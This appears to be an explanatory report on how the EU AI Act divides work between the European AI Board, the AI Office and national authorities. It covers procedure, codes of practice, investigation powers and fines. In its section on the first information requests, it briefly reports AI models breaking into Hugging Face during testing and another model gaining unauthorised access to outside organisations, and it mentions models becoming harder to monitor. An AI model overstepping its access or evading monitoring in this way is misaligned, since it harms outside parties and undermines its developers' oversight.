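# The European Artificial Intelligence Board and the European AI Office: who does what under the EU AI Act

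## What are the Board and the AI Office, and why are there two bodies?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, according to the European Commission's help site for the law. Two bodies carry it out at EU level. The European Artificial Intelligence Board (the Board) has one representative from each of the 27 member states and gives advice. The European AI Office (the AI Office) is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and it alone supervises the general-purpose AI models on which many AI products run. National authorities supervise most of the products themselves, although the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law of 8 July 2026 from the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, moved supervision of certain AI systems to the AI Office.

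The Act sorts AI systems by risk. *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, a December 2023 statement by the European Commission, gives examples of each level. The law bans systems for social scoring. Companies that make AI for medical devices or recruitment have strict duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. People who talk to a chatbot should know that it is a machine, and spam filters carry no obligations.

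### Models and systems, providers and deployers

Whether a national authority or the Commission is responsible for a case depends first on whether it concerns an AI system or a general-purpose AI model. *Article 3*, the page of the European Commission's help site that gives the Act's definitions, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It is the product or service that people use. A general-purpose AI model is a component that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, names OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. A chatbot is a system, and the model that writes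 its answers may also be part of another company's tool for sorting job applications.

The companies involved also have separate roles. A provider develops a model or a system, or pays someone else to develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. For the job application tool, the AI laboratory is the provider of the model, the software company is the provider of the system, and the employer who screens applicants with it is the deployer. If a laboratory sells such a tool itself, it is the provider of both the model and the system.

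Each member state has to designate at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority. The notifying authority chooses the independent bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale. The market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market, and can request documents, evaluate a system and impose fines. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name these authorities and a single point of contact. Marcelin found only eight contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. The list may understate how many countries had chosen an authority, but it suggests that the national side of the system started late.

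### The Board

According to the European Commission's *Article 65* page, each member state designates one representative to the Board for a three-year term, which it can renew once. The representative must have relevant powers in their country, serve as its single contact point for the Board, and be able to coordinate the national authorities that apply the Act.

One of the representatives chairs the Board. The representatives adopt its rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority, and those rules set out how the chair is selected and for how long. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes part as an observer. So do Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, the three countries in the European Economic Area but outside the EU. The AI Office attends without a vote and provides the secretariat. The Board can invite other authorities and experts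 case by case.

The Board has two standing sub-groups, for national market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities, and can set up more. It first met on 10 September 2024, and the European Commission lists the Board's tenth meeting for 18 November 2026. The Board advises and coordinates, while other bodies have the power to investigate or fine companies.

### The AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office by its own decision, before the AI Act became law. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February 2024. Parliament endorsed the Act on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. The Commission said the matter was urgent because it wanted to start preparing as soon as possible after the political agreement of December 2023.

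Under the decision, the office is part of the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission's digital department, and is subject to its annual management plan. The office's officials come from the department's existing or redeployed staff. The Digital Europe Programme, an EU funding scheme, pays for external staff and operations. According to a footnote, the office is not a "European Office" as defined in the EU's budget law, so its name gives it no special status under that law.

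Under the decision, the office develops methods and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models, watches for unforeseen risks from them, and investigates possible infringements. It helps the Commission prepare decisions, guidelines and implementing acts, which are binding measures that apply a law in detail. It must also support the faster development and use of trustworthy AI and contribute to the EU's competitiveness. The office's structure reflects this second role. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page showed more than 125 staff and six units in May 2026. Two units, "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety", have names that refer to supervision, while the other four cover research, innovation, health and social uses of AI.

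The AI Act contains little about the AI Office as an organisation. The European Commission's *Article 64* page has two sentences, which require the Commission to develop Union expertise in AI through the office and member states to facilitate the office's tasks. The key wording on its legal status is in Article 3(47), which defines the office as "the Commission's function" of helping to implement the rules and oversee AI models and systems, and adds that references to the office "shall be construed as references to the Commission".

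The AI Office has no legal personality of its own. It can prepare decisions, but the Commission makes them. Wherever the Act says "AI Office", it means the Commission. Under Article 65, for example, the Commission attends the Board's meetings without a vote, convenes them when the chair asks, and prepares the agenda. The Board's members are officials designated by their own countries, so a disagreement between the Board and the AI Office is a disagreement between member states and the Commission. They had bargained over this arrangement for more than two years before the Act became law.

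### Three designs for one law

When the Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, it included a single Union-level body, a Board, which it planned to control closely. Article 57 of the proposal, reproduced beside Parliament's amendments in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), reads: "The Board shall be chaired by the Commission." The Commission would also have convened the meetings and prepared the agenda, and the rules of procedure would have needed its consent. *Proposal for AI Act* (Gross, 2021), a Commission official's slides for a Council working party, shows the Commission as the Board's secretariat too. The Board's members, the heads of the national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, would have advised and assisted the Commission. National authorities would have applied the law to companies.

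The Council of the EU, where the ministers of the member states negotiate, adopted a position on 6 December 2022 that removed the Commission as chair of the Board. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the text before the ministers, has a member-state representative chair the Board and the Commission attend without a vote. The Council wanted "greater autonomy" for the Board, which would now advise the member states as well as the Commission and could issue opinions on its own initiative. The Council also narrowed the Commission's discretion over common technical specifications.

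The Council took a similar approach to general-purpose AI. It added a new title under which certain requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems, but only once an implementing act had specified how. The Council chose this procedure so that member states would "keep the final say". The governance chapters of its text did not provide for a central supervisor for general-purpose AI.

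In June 2023, Parliament adopted amendments that replaced the Board with an AI Office. They passed by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The office was to be "an independent body of the Union" with legal personality, a seat in Brussels and its own budget. A management board would make the strategic decisions, with one vote for each national supervisory authority and a non-voting seat for the Commission. The management board would appoint an executive director, who could take no instructions from any government or other body. The office would answer to Parliament and the Council.

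The powers Parliament listed for this office were weaker than its status suggested, and did not include the power to fine developers. The office would coordinate joint investigations, mediate between national authorities and issue opinions. For "foundation models", Parliament's term for roughly what the law now calls general-purpose AI models, it would monitor compliance, hold regular talks with developers and keep a record of large training runs.

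| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | AI Act in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union-level body | Board | Board | Independent AI Office | Board, and AI Office inside the Commission |
| National members | Heads of supervisory authorities | One representative per member state | One representative per supervisory authority, on the management board | One representative per member state |
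| Chair | Commission | Member-state representative | Voting member of the management board | Member-state representative |
| Rules of procedure | Simple majority, with the Commission's consent | Two-thirds majority | Two-thirds majority | Two-thirds majority |
| General-purpose AI | No separate title | Requirements through an implementing act | Monitoring by the AI Office | Supervision and enforcement of the model rules by the Commission alone |

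### What the negotiators took from each

The final Act's rules for the Board, in Article 65, closely follow the Council's draft, including the three-year terms and the requirements for representatives. One visible difference is that the Act uses "AI Office" in some places where the Council had written "the Commission". This makes no legal difference, because under Article 3(47) references to the AI Office are read as references to the Commission.

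Parliament supplied the AI Office's name and the idea of a Union body that monitors models, but it did not get the independence it had wanted for that body. It had also proposed a separate advisory forum for industry, civil society and researchers, while the Council had wanted a stakeholder sub-group within the Board. The deal included a forum to give the Board technical expertise, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council reach provisional agreement on AI Act*, a news report from a British society for technology law.

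The Commission lost the chair of the Board but kept the secretariat. It also gained the job of enforcing the new rules on general-purpose models, a larger role than the governance articles in any of the three drafts had given a Union-level body. In its statement on the deal, the Commission said that market surveillance authorities would supervise at national level, and that a new office within the Commission would coordinate them and enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

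The Act came to have two bodies because the negotiators split up the single organisation Parliament had proposed, in which national representatives would have been in charge of the expert staff. The negotiators kept the representatives together in the Board and placed the staff in the Commission. The representatives can advise the staff but cannot appoint their director or set their budget.

### Why general-purpose models led to a central supervisor

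In the preamble to its January 2024 decision, the European Commission justified creating the AI Office by citing the complexity and growing use of AI, "especially when based on the most advanced models". It saw a need for EU-level expertise and for a structure that would follow advances in models, work with scientists and play a key role in testing, investigations and enforcement.

A further reason, suggested by the Act's definitions, is that a fault in a model can reach every product that uses it. A national authority that examines a recruitment tool is examining one product, but the model inside it may run in many others across the EU. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk along these lines, as a risk specific to the most capable models that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". If 27 authorities each evaluated the same model, they would repeat difficult technical work and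 could reach different conclusions, and the provider would have to deal with all of them.

This is a good argument for having one supervisor for models, but it doesn't settle whether that supervisor should be part of the Commission, since Parliament's independent office would have been just as central. Neither the January decision nor the Commission's statement on the deal explains why the negotiators preferred the Commission. Speed was probably a factor, because the rules on general-purpose models were due to apply twelve months after the Act entered into force. The Commission could set up an office by its own decision, staff it with officials it already employed and have it running within a month. Parliament's office could not have started until the Act was law, and it would then have needed a management board, an executive director and a budget.

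## How does the AI Office run the Board's work, and how much does the Board's advice count?

The AI Office does almost all the work that supports the Board's decisions. It convenes the meetings, drafts the agenda, sends out the documents, chairs the sub-groups and writes the minutes. Only the member states vote, but they vote mostly on advice, which the Commission can decline to follow.

### From a request to a vote

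Article 65(8) of the AI Act only outlines the AI Office's role as secretariat. The European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) settled the details in the rules of procedure it adopted in September 2024. Under these rules, the AI Office convenes meetings in consultation with the chair, so it does not have to wait for a request. It must convene a meeting if the chair or a simple majority of the members (14 of the 27) asks. Members get 30 days' notice of an in-person meeting and, in principle, ten days' notice of an online one.

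The AI Office then drafts the agenda, again in consultation with the chair. Any member can suggest an item. If at least three member states make a reasoned request, the AI Office "should" add the item, a weaker word than the "shall" in most of the rules. The members adopt the agenda at the start of the meeting and can change it, so the AI Office cannot keep a subject off it against their will. The AI Office has more control over how well members can prepare, because it has to send documents only seven days before the meeting, or three in urgent cases if the chair approves. This leaves little time for a ministry that needs to consult several national authorities.

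Each member state has one vote. The Board aims for consensus, and the chair can declare a document adopted if no member objects. Any member can ask for a formal vote, which a simple majority of all members decides.

The chair and the AI Office can also propose a written procedure, in which members vote on a document without meeting. Members have at least five working days to reply, and those who do not reply count as agreeing. A majority of members can stop the procedure and force a meeting, but 14 governments would have to act within the deadline, so the rule favours adopting the circulated text.

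### Sub-groups

The AI Office has a stronger position in the sub-groups, where members examine specific issues before the Board does. It proposes each sub-group's terms of reference in consultation with the Board's chair, and the Board adopts them. It also chairs each sub-group, although the members may elect a co-chair from among themselves. By the time a text reaches the Board, the AI Office may also have drafted the minutes of the sub-group's discussion.

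At its first meeting, the Board agreed to set up its sub-groups in phases. It left the two standing groups that the Act requires until the second half of 2025. In a letter to the member states' ambassadors dated 28 July 2025, *Member States' nominations for 'Phase III' AI Board sub-groups* (European Commission, 2025), the AI Office asked for one technical-level representative and one substitute for each group by 15 September. Some countries had not yet designated their market surveillance and notifying authorities, so the AI Office advised them to nominate someone provisionally from the body they expected to choose.

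The market surveillance group also serves as the AI Act's "administrative cooperation group", a type of forum under the EU's general law on product checks. In that role it can adopt its own recommendations, which gives national enforcers some independence from both the Board and the AI Office.

The Board added a sub-group on transparency when the Commission began work on a code of practice and guidelines for transparent AI systems. The AI Office's director, Sioli (2025), signed the letter *Member States' nominations AI Board sub-group on transparency* on 3 October. She gave governments twelve days, until 15 October, to nominate an expert and announced a first meeting for 23 October.

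### The dispute over the chair

The 2024 rules gave the chair to Hungary, Poland and Denmark in turn until the end of 2025, the same order in which they held the rotating presidency of the Council. The Board was to decide by 1 January 2026 how to select later chairs and how long they would serve. A six-month term is short for the chair of a body that meets every few months. Poland's term, for example, covered two meetings, while the secretariat stayed the same throughout.

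Austria proposed a plan that would give more power to an elected chair and could significantly reduce the Commission's influence, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission's influence in AI regulatory body facing challenge* for the regulatory news service MLex. The plan would also clarify the AI Office's role, change the procedures for meetings and decisions, and redefine the Board's relations with its working groups. Senior national officials were to discuss it on 24 October 2025, the day of the Board's fifth meeting.

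In early November, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI regulators' body set for staged reform* that member states were discussing how long an elected chair's mandate should be and that the first election could take place in December. Three weeks later, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* that the member states had failed to agree on how to approach the changes and that the rotation would probably continue until June 2026. Cyprus, next in the rotation, chaired the Board's meeting in March 2026.

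The Commission has no vote on the rules of procedure, so it could not have blocked the Austrian plan by itself. Any change needs a two-thirds majority, or 18 of the 27 member states. According to Bertuzzi, the obstacle was disagreement among the governments that stood to gain influence from the reform.

### What happens at the meetings

The rules require the Board to meet at least twice a year. It met twice in 2024, and the European Commission lists four meetings each for 2025 and 2026. The Commission is not legally a member of the Board, although its press release on the first meeting, *Artificial Intelligence Board kicks off work on uptake of AI* (2024), described the Board as made up of high-level representatives from the Commission and all the member states.

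The minutes of the Board's third meeting, the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), show that the Commission or the AI Office gave a presentation or an update on each of the six items between the opening and closing remarks. Poland chaired the meeting in Brussels on 24 March 2025, and every member state except Romania attended. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, presented plans for a new AI strategy. The AI Office covered its recent and upcoming guidelines and the third draft of the code of practice for general-purpose models, and its safety team gave a technical briefing.

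The members adopted the agenda and made all their other decisions by consensus. One representative proposed a sub-group to review the Board's rules of procedure, and the others agreed. The secretariats of two European Parliament committees asked to become observers, but the members put off the decision for further analysis.

The main complaint, made by several members, was that the Commission should consult member states more and give them longer to respond. The AI Office planned two online briefings for April, one on the draft code and one on the guidelines about banned practices and the definition of an AI system. These would let members ask questions but would not give them longer to respond. Members had more success when they asked for guidance on notifying authorities and a more coordinated approach to penalties, as the AI Office agreed to work on both. They also got technical standards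 onto the agenda for the next meeting.

The minutes refer to "several" members without naming countries, so outsiders can rarely connect an objection, or a later change in a draft, with a particular government. When one member brought up how detailed the minutes should be, the Board agreed that anyone who wants a position recorded must ask for this while speaking.

Member states provide some of the content of the Board's work. At the second meeting, in December 2024, Austria and Norway presented on AI literacy, and Malta, Finland and Slovenia described their national arrangements, according to the European Commission. The sub-group on standards surveyed national delegations about where they needed more or clearer standards, and the Board endorsed the sub-group's report.

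The best public evidence that the Board's comments reach a draft comes from its seventh meeting, on 20 March 2026. The experts drafting a code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content presented their second version there. According to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026), this draft incorporated contributions that member states had submitted through the Board. It also drew on comments from members of the European Parliament and hundreds of other participants. The Board had some effect on the text, but outsiders cannot measure how much because the Commission did not identify which passages came from whom.

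### How much the advice counts

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 66* page lists the Board's tasks. The Board may help to coordinate national authorities, share expertise among them and bring their administrative practices closer together. It may advise on the enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, and it gives the Commission opinions on "qualified alerts", which are warnings about such models from a panel of independent scientists. It can also issue recommendations and opinions on its own initiative about almost anything in the Act, including codes of practice, guidelines, draft implementing acts and possible changes to the lists of banned and high-risk uses. None of these tasks lets the Board order a company, a national authority or the Commission to do anything.

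The Board's influence over the Commission depends on the procedure. It is weakest where the Commission only informs the members, as in the technical briefings. They can ask questions, but the Commission has no duty to act on what they say. The Board has more influence when the Commission consults it, because members see a text while the Commission can still change it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the Commission to "involve the Board" when it issues guidelines under Article 96, but does not specify how early or for how long.

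The Board's advice carries the most weight when the Commission must take "utmost account" of its opinion. The Omnibus uses this wording for the Board in three places: codes of practice for general-purpose models, codes on AI-generated content, and guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale. The Commission must consider the opinion seriously but still makes the decision. The amended articles do not require the Commission to publish the Board's opinion or explain why it didn't follow it.

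The same law sets a stricter rule for how the AI Office handles requests from national authorities. If one of them asks the office to examine a system it supervises, the office must take utmost account of the request and, within four months, either announce that it will act or explain why it won't. The law attaches no similar duty to the Board's opinions.

### The committee that can block the Commission

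Member states have more power in a separate committee, which votes on certain implementing acts under Article 98 of the Act. Like the Board, it consists of member state representatives, but a Commission official chairs it and has no vote.

The committee follows the EU's "examination procedure". The Commission submits a draft, and the members vote by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 countries with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The Commission adopts the draft if such a majority supports it. If such a majority opposes it, the Commission cannot adopt it, but can submit an amended version or go to an appeal committee. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission can usually adopt the draft unless a simple majority of the members opposes it.

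A government that objects to a Commission plan therefore has a better chance of stopping it in the committee than in the Board. A large enough group of countries can stop the plan in the committee, even though the Commission chairs it. A member state chairs the Board, but the Board can only advise, even when all 27 countries agree.

### Codes of practice

The Board has had a role in codes of practice, and the committee could have one too. A code is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose models, and on 1 August 2025 the Commission and the Board confirmed in separate documents that it was adequate. The Commission found that it met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, which set out the duties of model providers, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI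 Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, notes that the Commission expected a separate assessment from the Board.

They did so again on 9 July 2026 for the code on AI-generated content. The European Commission describes the code as an adequate tool for meeting the Act's requirements on marking and labelling such content.

Both assessments followed the original Article 56(6), which required the AI Office and the Board to assess whether a code covered the relevant duties and to publish their assessment. The article had no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. If the Board had found a code inadequate, the Commission would have lacked the joint finding that the Act called for, and providers might have hesitated to rely on the code. This gave the Board some leverage, but it approved both codes without having to use it.

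The Omnibus ended the joint assessment of codes. The law was signed on 8 July 2026, the day before the second assessment, and took effect on 27 July. The Commission now assesses codes and the Board gives an opinion. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's option of approving a code by implementing act. Such an act, which required a vote in the Article 98 committee, would have given the code general validity across the EU.

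| | Original AI Act | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codes for general-purpose models, Article 56(6) | AI Office and Board assess the code; Commission may approve it by implementing act | Commission assesses the code, taking utmost account of the Board's opinion |
| Codes on AI-generated content, Article 50(7) | Commission may approve the code by implementing act, under the Article 56(6) procedure | Commission assesses the code, taking utmost account of the Board's opinion |
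| Plan for monitoring high-risk systems after sale, Article 72(3) | Commission sets a template by implementing act | Commission issues guidance with a voluntary template, taking utmost account of the Board's opinion |

In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council justify removing the implementing acts by arguing that the Commission should set uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and that codes have limited legal effect because following one does not give a company a legal presumption of compliance. This is a reasonable case for dropping the approval step, especially since the Commission was never obliged to use it. But this reasoning doesn't explain why the Board should stop assessing codes alongside the Commission, and the preamble gives no other reason for that change.

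After the assessment, the Board and the Commission must still regularly monitor whether a code achieves its objectives. If the Commission finds a code on AI-generated content inadequate, it may impose common rules by implementing act, and the member states would vote on those rules in the committee. Article 56(9), which the Omnibus left unchanged, allows the same for general-purpose models.

The Omnibus also gave the Board a new task under Article 4(3), which says it "shall adopt recommendations" to help the Commission and the member states promote AI literacy, including by setting common objectives. Most of the tasks in Article 66 are optional, but this one is mandatory, and the Board rather than the Commission decides on the final text. However, AI literacy is a less contentious subject than the codes. The Omnibus also softened companies' own duty. They must now take measures to support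 their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

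## Who supervises which models and systems?

The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026, it has also been the only supervisor of AI systems that a model developer builds on its own model and of AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Board has a limited role in investigations of models and no role in decisions about these systems.

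### Powers over models

Under Article 88, only the Commission can supervise and enforce the Act's rules for model providers, and it must entrust this work to the AI Office. National market surveillance authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own tasks.

Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

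Articles 91 to 93 set out the steps of an investigation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, reproduces these articles in their current form. The Commission can start by requesting documents or information under Article 91, and the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before that. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn the provider about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

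The AI Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface, or to its source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but a recall only has to be necessary and appropriate. If the provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

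Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request, refuses access to a model or breaks the rules. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

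### The Board's part in an investigation

The AI Office has to consult the Board before it evaluates a model, but at the other steps it only has to inform the Board.

| Step | Who acts | The Board's part |
|---|---|---|
| Using the powers after a warning from the scientific panel, Article 90 | Commission, through the AI Office | Informed beforehand |
| Request for information, Article 91 | Commission | Informed |
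| Evaluation of a model, Article 92 | AI Office | Consulted beforehand |
| Request for measures, including a recall, Article 93 | Commission | Informed |
| Fine, Article 101 | Commission | Informed "as appropriate" |

The Board cannot block any of these steps. Article 92 requires the AI Office to consult the Board, but not to obtain its agreement or take "utmost account" of its view. If the AI Office skipped the consultation, a provider might be able to challenge the evaluation in court.

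The duty to inform the Board is also vague. Article 90(2) requires the AI Office to inform the Board of "any measure" under Articles 91 to 94 but sets no deadline, so the AI Office could do this after taking the measure. Because the requirement appears in a paragraph about warnings from the scientific panel, the AI Office could also argue that it applies only to cases that began with such a warning, although the words "any measure" suggest a broader duty.

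Member states have a binding vote, through the Article 98 committee, on some of the general rules for investigations, but not on individual cases. The Commission must use the committee's approval procedure to set detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. It published draft rules on investigations and fines on 12 March 2026, according to PPC Land, a trade news site for digital marketing.

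On 18 November 2026 the Board endorsed new rules of procedure that provide for an elected chair with a two-year term, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. This resolves the long dispute over the rotating chair. A stronger chair would not change the Board's role in investigations, because that role comes from the Act, which the Board cannot amend.

### The first information requests

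The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler described the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

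The documents were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from binding ones. Article 101 lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine.

The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September. More than 30 providers received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Some requests concerned the safety and security of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency and went mainly to providers that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a summary of their training data.

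By then, the AI Office was under pressure to act on a series of security incidents. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models, running in a test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

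On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), it was new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were part of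 the August round.

The Commission had sent both companies further questions by late November, according to Uuk's newsletter. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, three civil society groups called for evaluations, removal from the market and fines to follow. The Commission had apparently not yet taken any of these steps.

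Legal experts disagree about how far the Commission's powers extend in these cases, as Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, so a provider could argue that the Act does not cover an incident during a test. The argument would be weaker if customers were already using the model.

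### Which systems moved to the AI Office

The original Article 75(1) allowed the AI Office to supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, but it did not make this power exclusive. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the power exclusive and extended it in two ways.

Article 75(1)(a) now also covers systems whose provider belongs to the same undertaking, or corporate group, as the model's provider. A developer can no longer bring its chatbot under national supervision by selling it through a subsidiary. Article 75(1)(b) adds every AI system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. These services include Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Google Search, according to PPC Land.

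The preamble justifies the first change on the grounds that the Commission already has authority over models and that the systems built on them have wide reach. For platforms, it cites their potential to cause large social harms and the Commission's existing role under the Digital Services Act. One supervisor could examine the model, the chatbot and the platform together.

National authorities keep four kinds of system that Article 75(1)(a) would otherwise give to the AI Office:

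- systems related to products under the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure, under point 2 of Annex III
- systems from law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, in so far as Article 74(6) covers them
- systems for the administration of justice, under point 8 of Annex III

The exception for police, border authorities and banks matters only if such a body, or its group, provides both the model and the system. Its wording is odd because Article 74(6) deals only with financial institutions, so a strict reading could leave police and border authorities outside the exception.

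None of the four exceptions, as drafted, applies to systems on very large platforms. Under a separate rule, the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI systems that EU institutions use.

The AI Office supervises the providers of these systems, but it supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same corporate group. If an employer outside that group screens job applicants with a tool from the model's developer, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the employer. Both authorities may need to examine the same tool.

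For now, the AI Office has few rules to enforce against these systems. It can act against banned practices and breaches of transparency duties, such as failing to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### One model and three chatbots

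Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose model and three chatbots use it. The AI Office supervises the model in every case, but the supervisor of the chatbot varies.

| Chatbot | Supervisor of the model | Supervisor of the chatbot's provider |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | AI Office | AI Office |
| A chatbot that an unrelated company builds on the model | AI Office | National market surveillance authority |
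| A chatbot integrated into a very large online platform | AI Office | AI Office, whoever built the chatbot |

When a developer offers a chatbot built on its own model, the AI Office can examine the model and the chatbot together. It applies the rules for systems if the chatbot fails to tell users that it is a machine, and the rules for models if the developer has not published a summary of the training data.

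The national authority that supervises the unrelated company's chatbot has no competence over the model, which is the chatbot's most important component. If the chatbot is high-risk, for example because it assesses job applicants, and the authority cannot finish its investigation without information about the model, Article 75(3) allows it to ask the AI Office. The AI Office must send the information it considers relevant within 30 days. If the model's developer later bought the company, supervision of the chatbot would move to the AI Office even if the product stayed the same.

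The AI Office supervises a chatbot inside a very large platform whether or not the chatbot's provider also made the model. An independent company could therefore have a national supervisor for the chatbot on its own website and the AI Office for the version inside the platform. If the platform's owner only deploys the company's chatbot, a national authority supervises the owner's duties as a deployer. If the owner offers the chatbot under its own name, it may become the provider, in which case the AI Office would supervise the owner.

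The Digital Services Act also applies to the platform. According to the Omnibus's preamble, the Commission should start with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

### Investigations and penalties for systems

Under Article 75a, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. It can act on its own initiative or after a complaint. It can ask for information by simple request, which a company may decline to answer, or by a decision that the company must obey. It can also order access to a system and require the company to keep its data.

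The AI Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices. The articles on models give it no equivalent power to enter premises. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can rule on the legality of the AI Office's decision.

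A company can offer commitments during an investigation. Under Article 75b, the AI Office can make these commitments binding and end the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks them, the facts change or the company gave misleading information. If commitments don't end the case, the AI Office sends the company its preliminary findings and can then adopt a decision of non-compliance under Article 75c.

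The maximum fine is 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million for a banned practice, 3 percent or €15 million for most other breaches, and 1 percent or €7.5 million for misleading information. For large companies, the higher figure applies in each case. The AI Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company resists an inspection or ignores a decision. It must publish its decisions on commitments, non-compliance and penalties.

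People can report suspected breaches through three channels, according to PPC Land. Anyone can use an online tool to complain about a system under the AI Office's exclusive competence. Companies that build on another provider's model can complain about that provider by email. Both kinds of complainant must give their name, and the company under investigation may get access to the file, which could discourage a small firm from complaining about the supplier of its model. Whistleblowers with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously through a separate tool.

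The AI Office can pass a complaint about a system to a national authority if the complainant agrees. The Office has no fixed deadline for deciding whether to act on a complaint from the public.

### What national authorities keep

If a national authority has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach involving a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the office to act under Article 75(2a). The authority must name the provider or deployer, describe the facts and identify the rules that the company may have broken. The AI Office must answer within four months.

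The deadline covers only the AI Office's decision whether to use its powers, and the investigation can take longer. If the Office goes ahead, it must report major developments and the outcome. If it declines, the national authority cannot take over the case.

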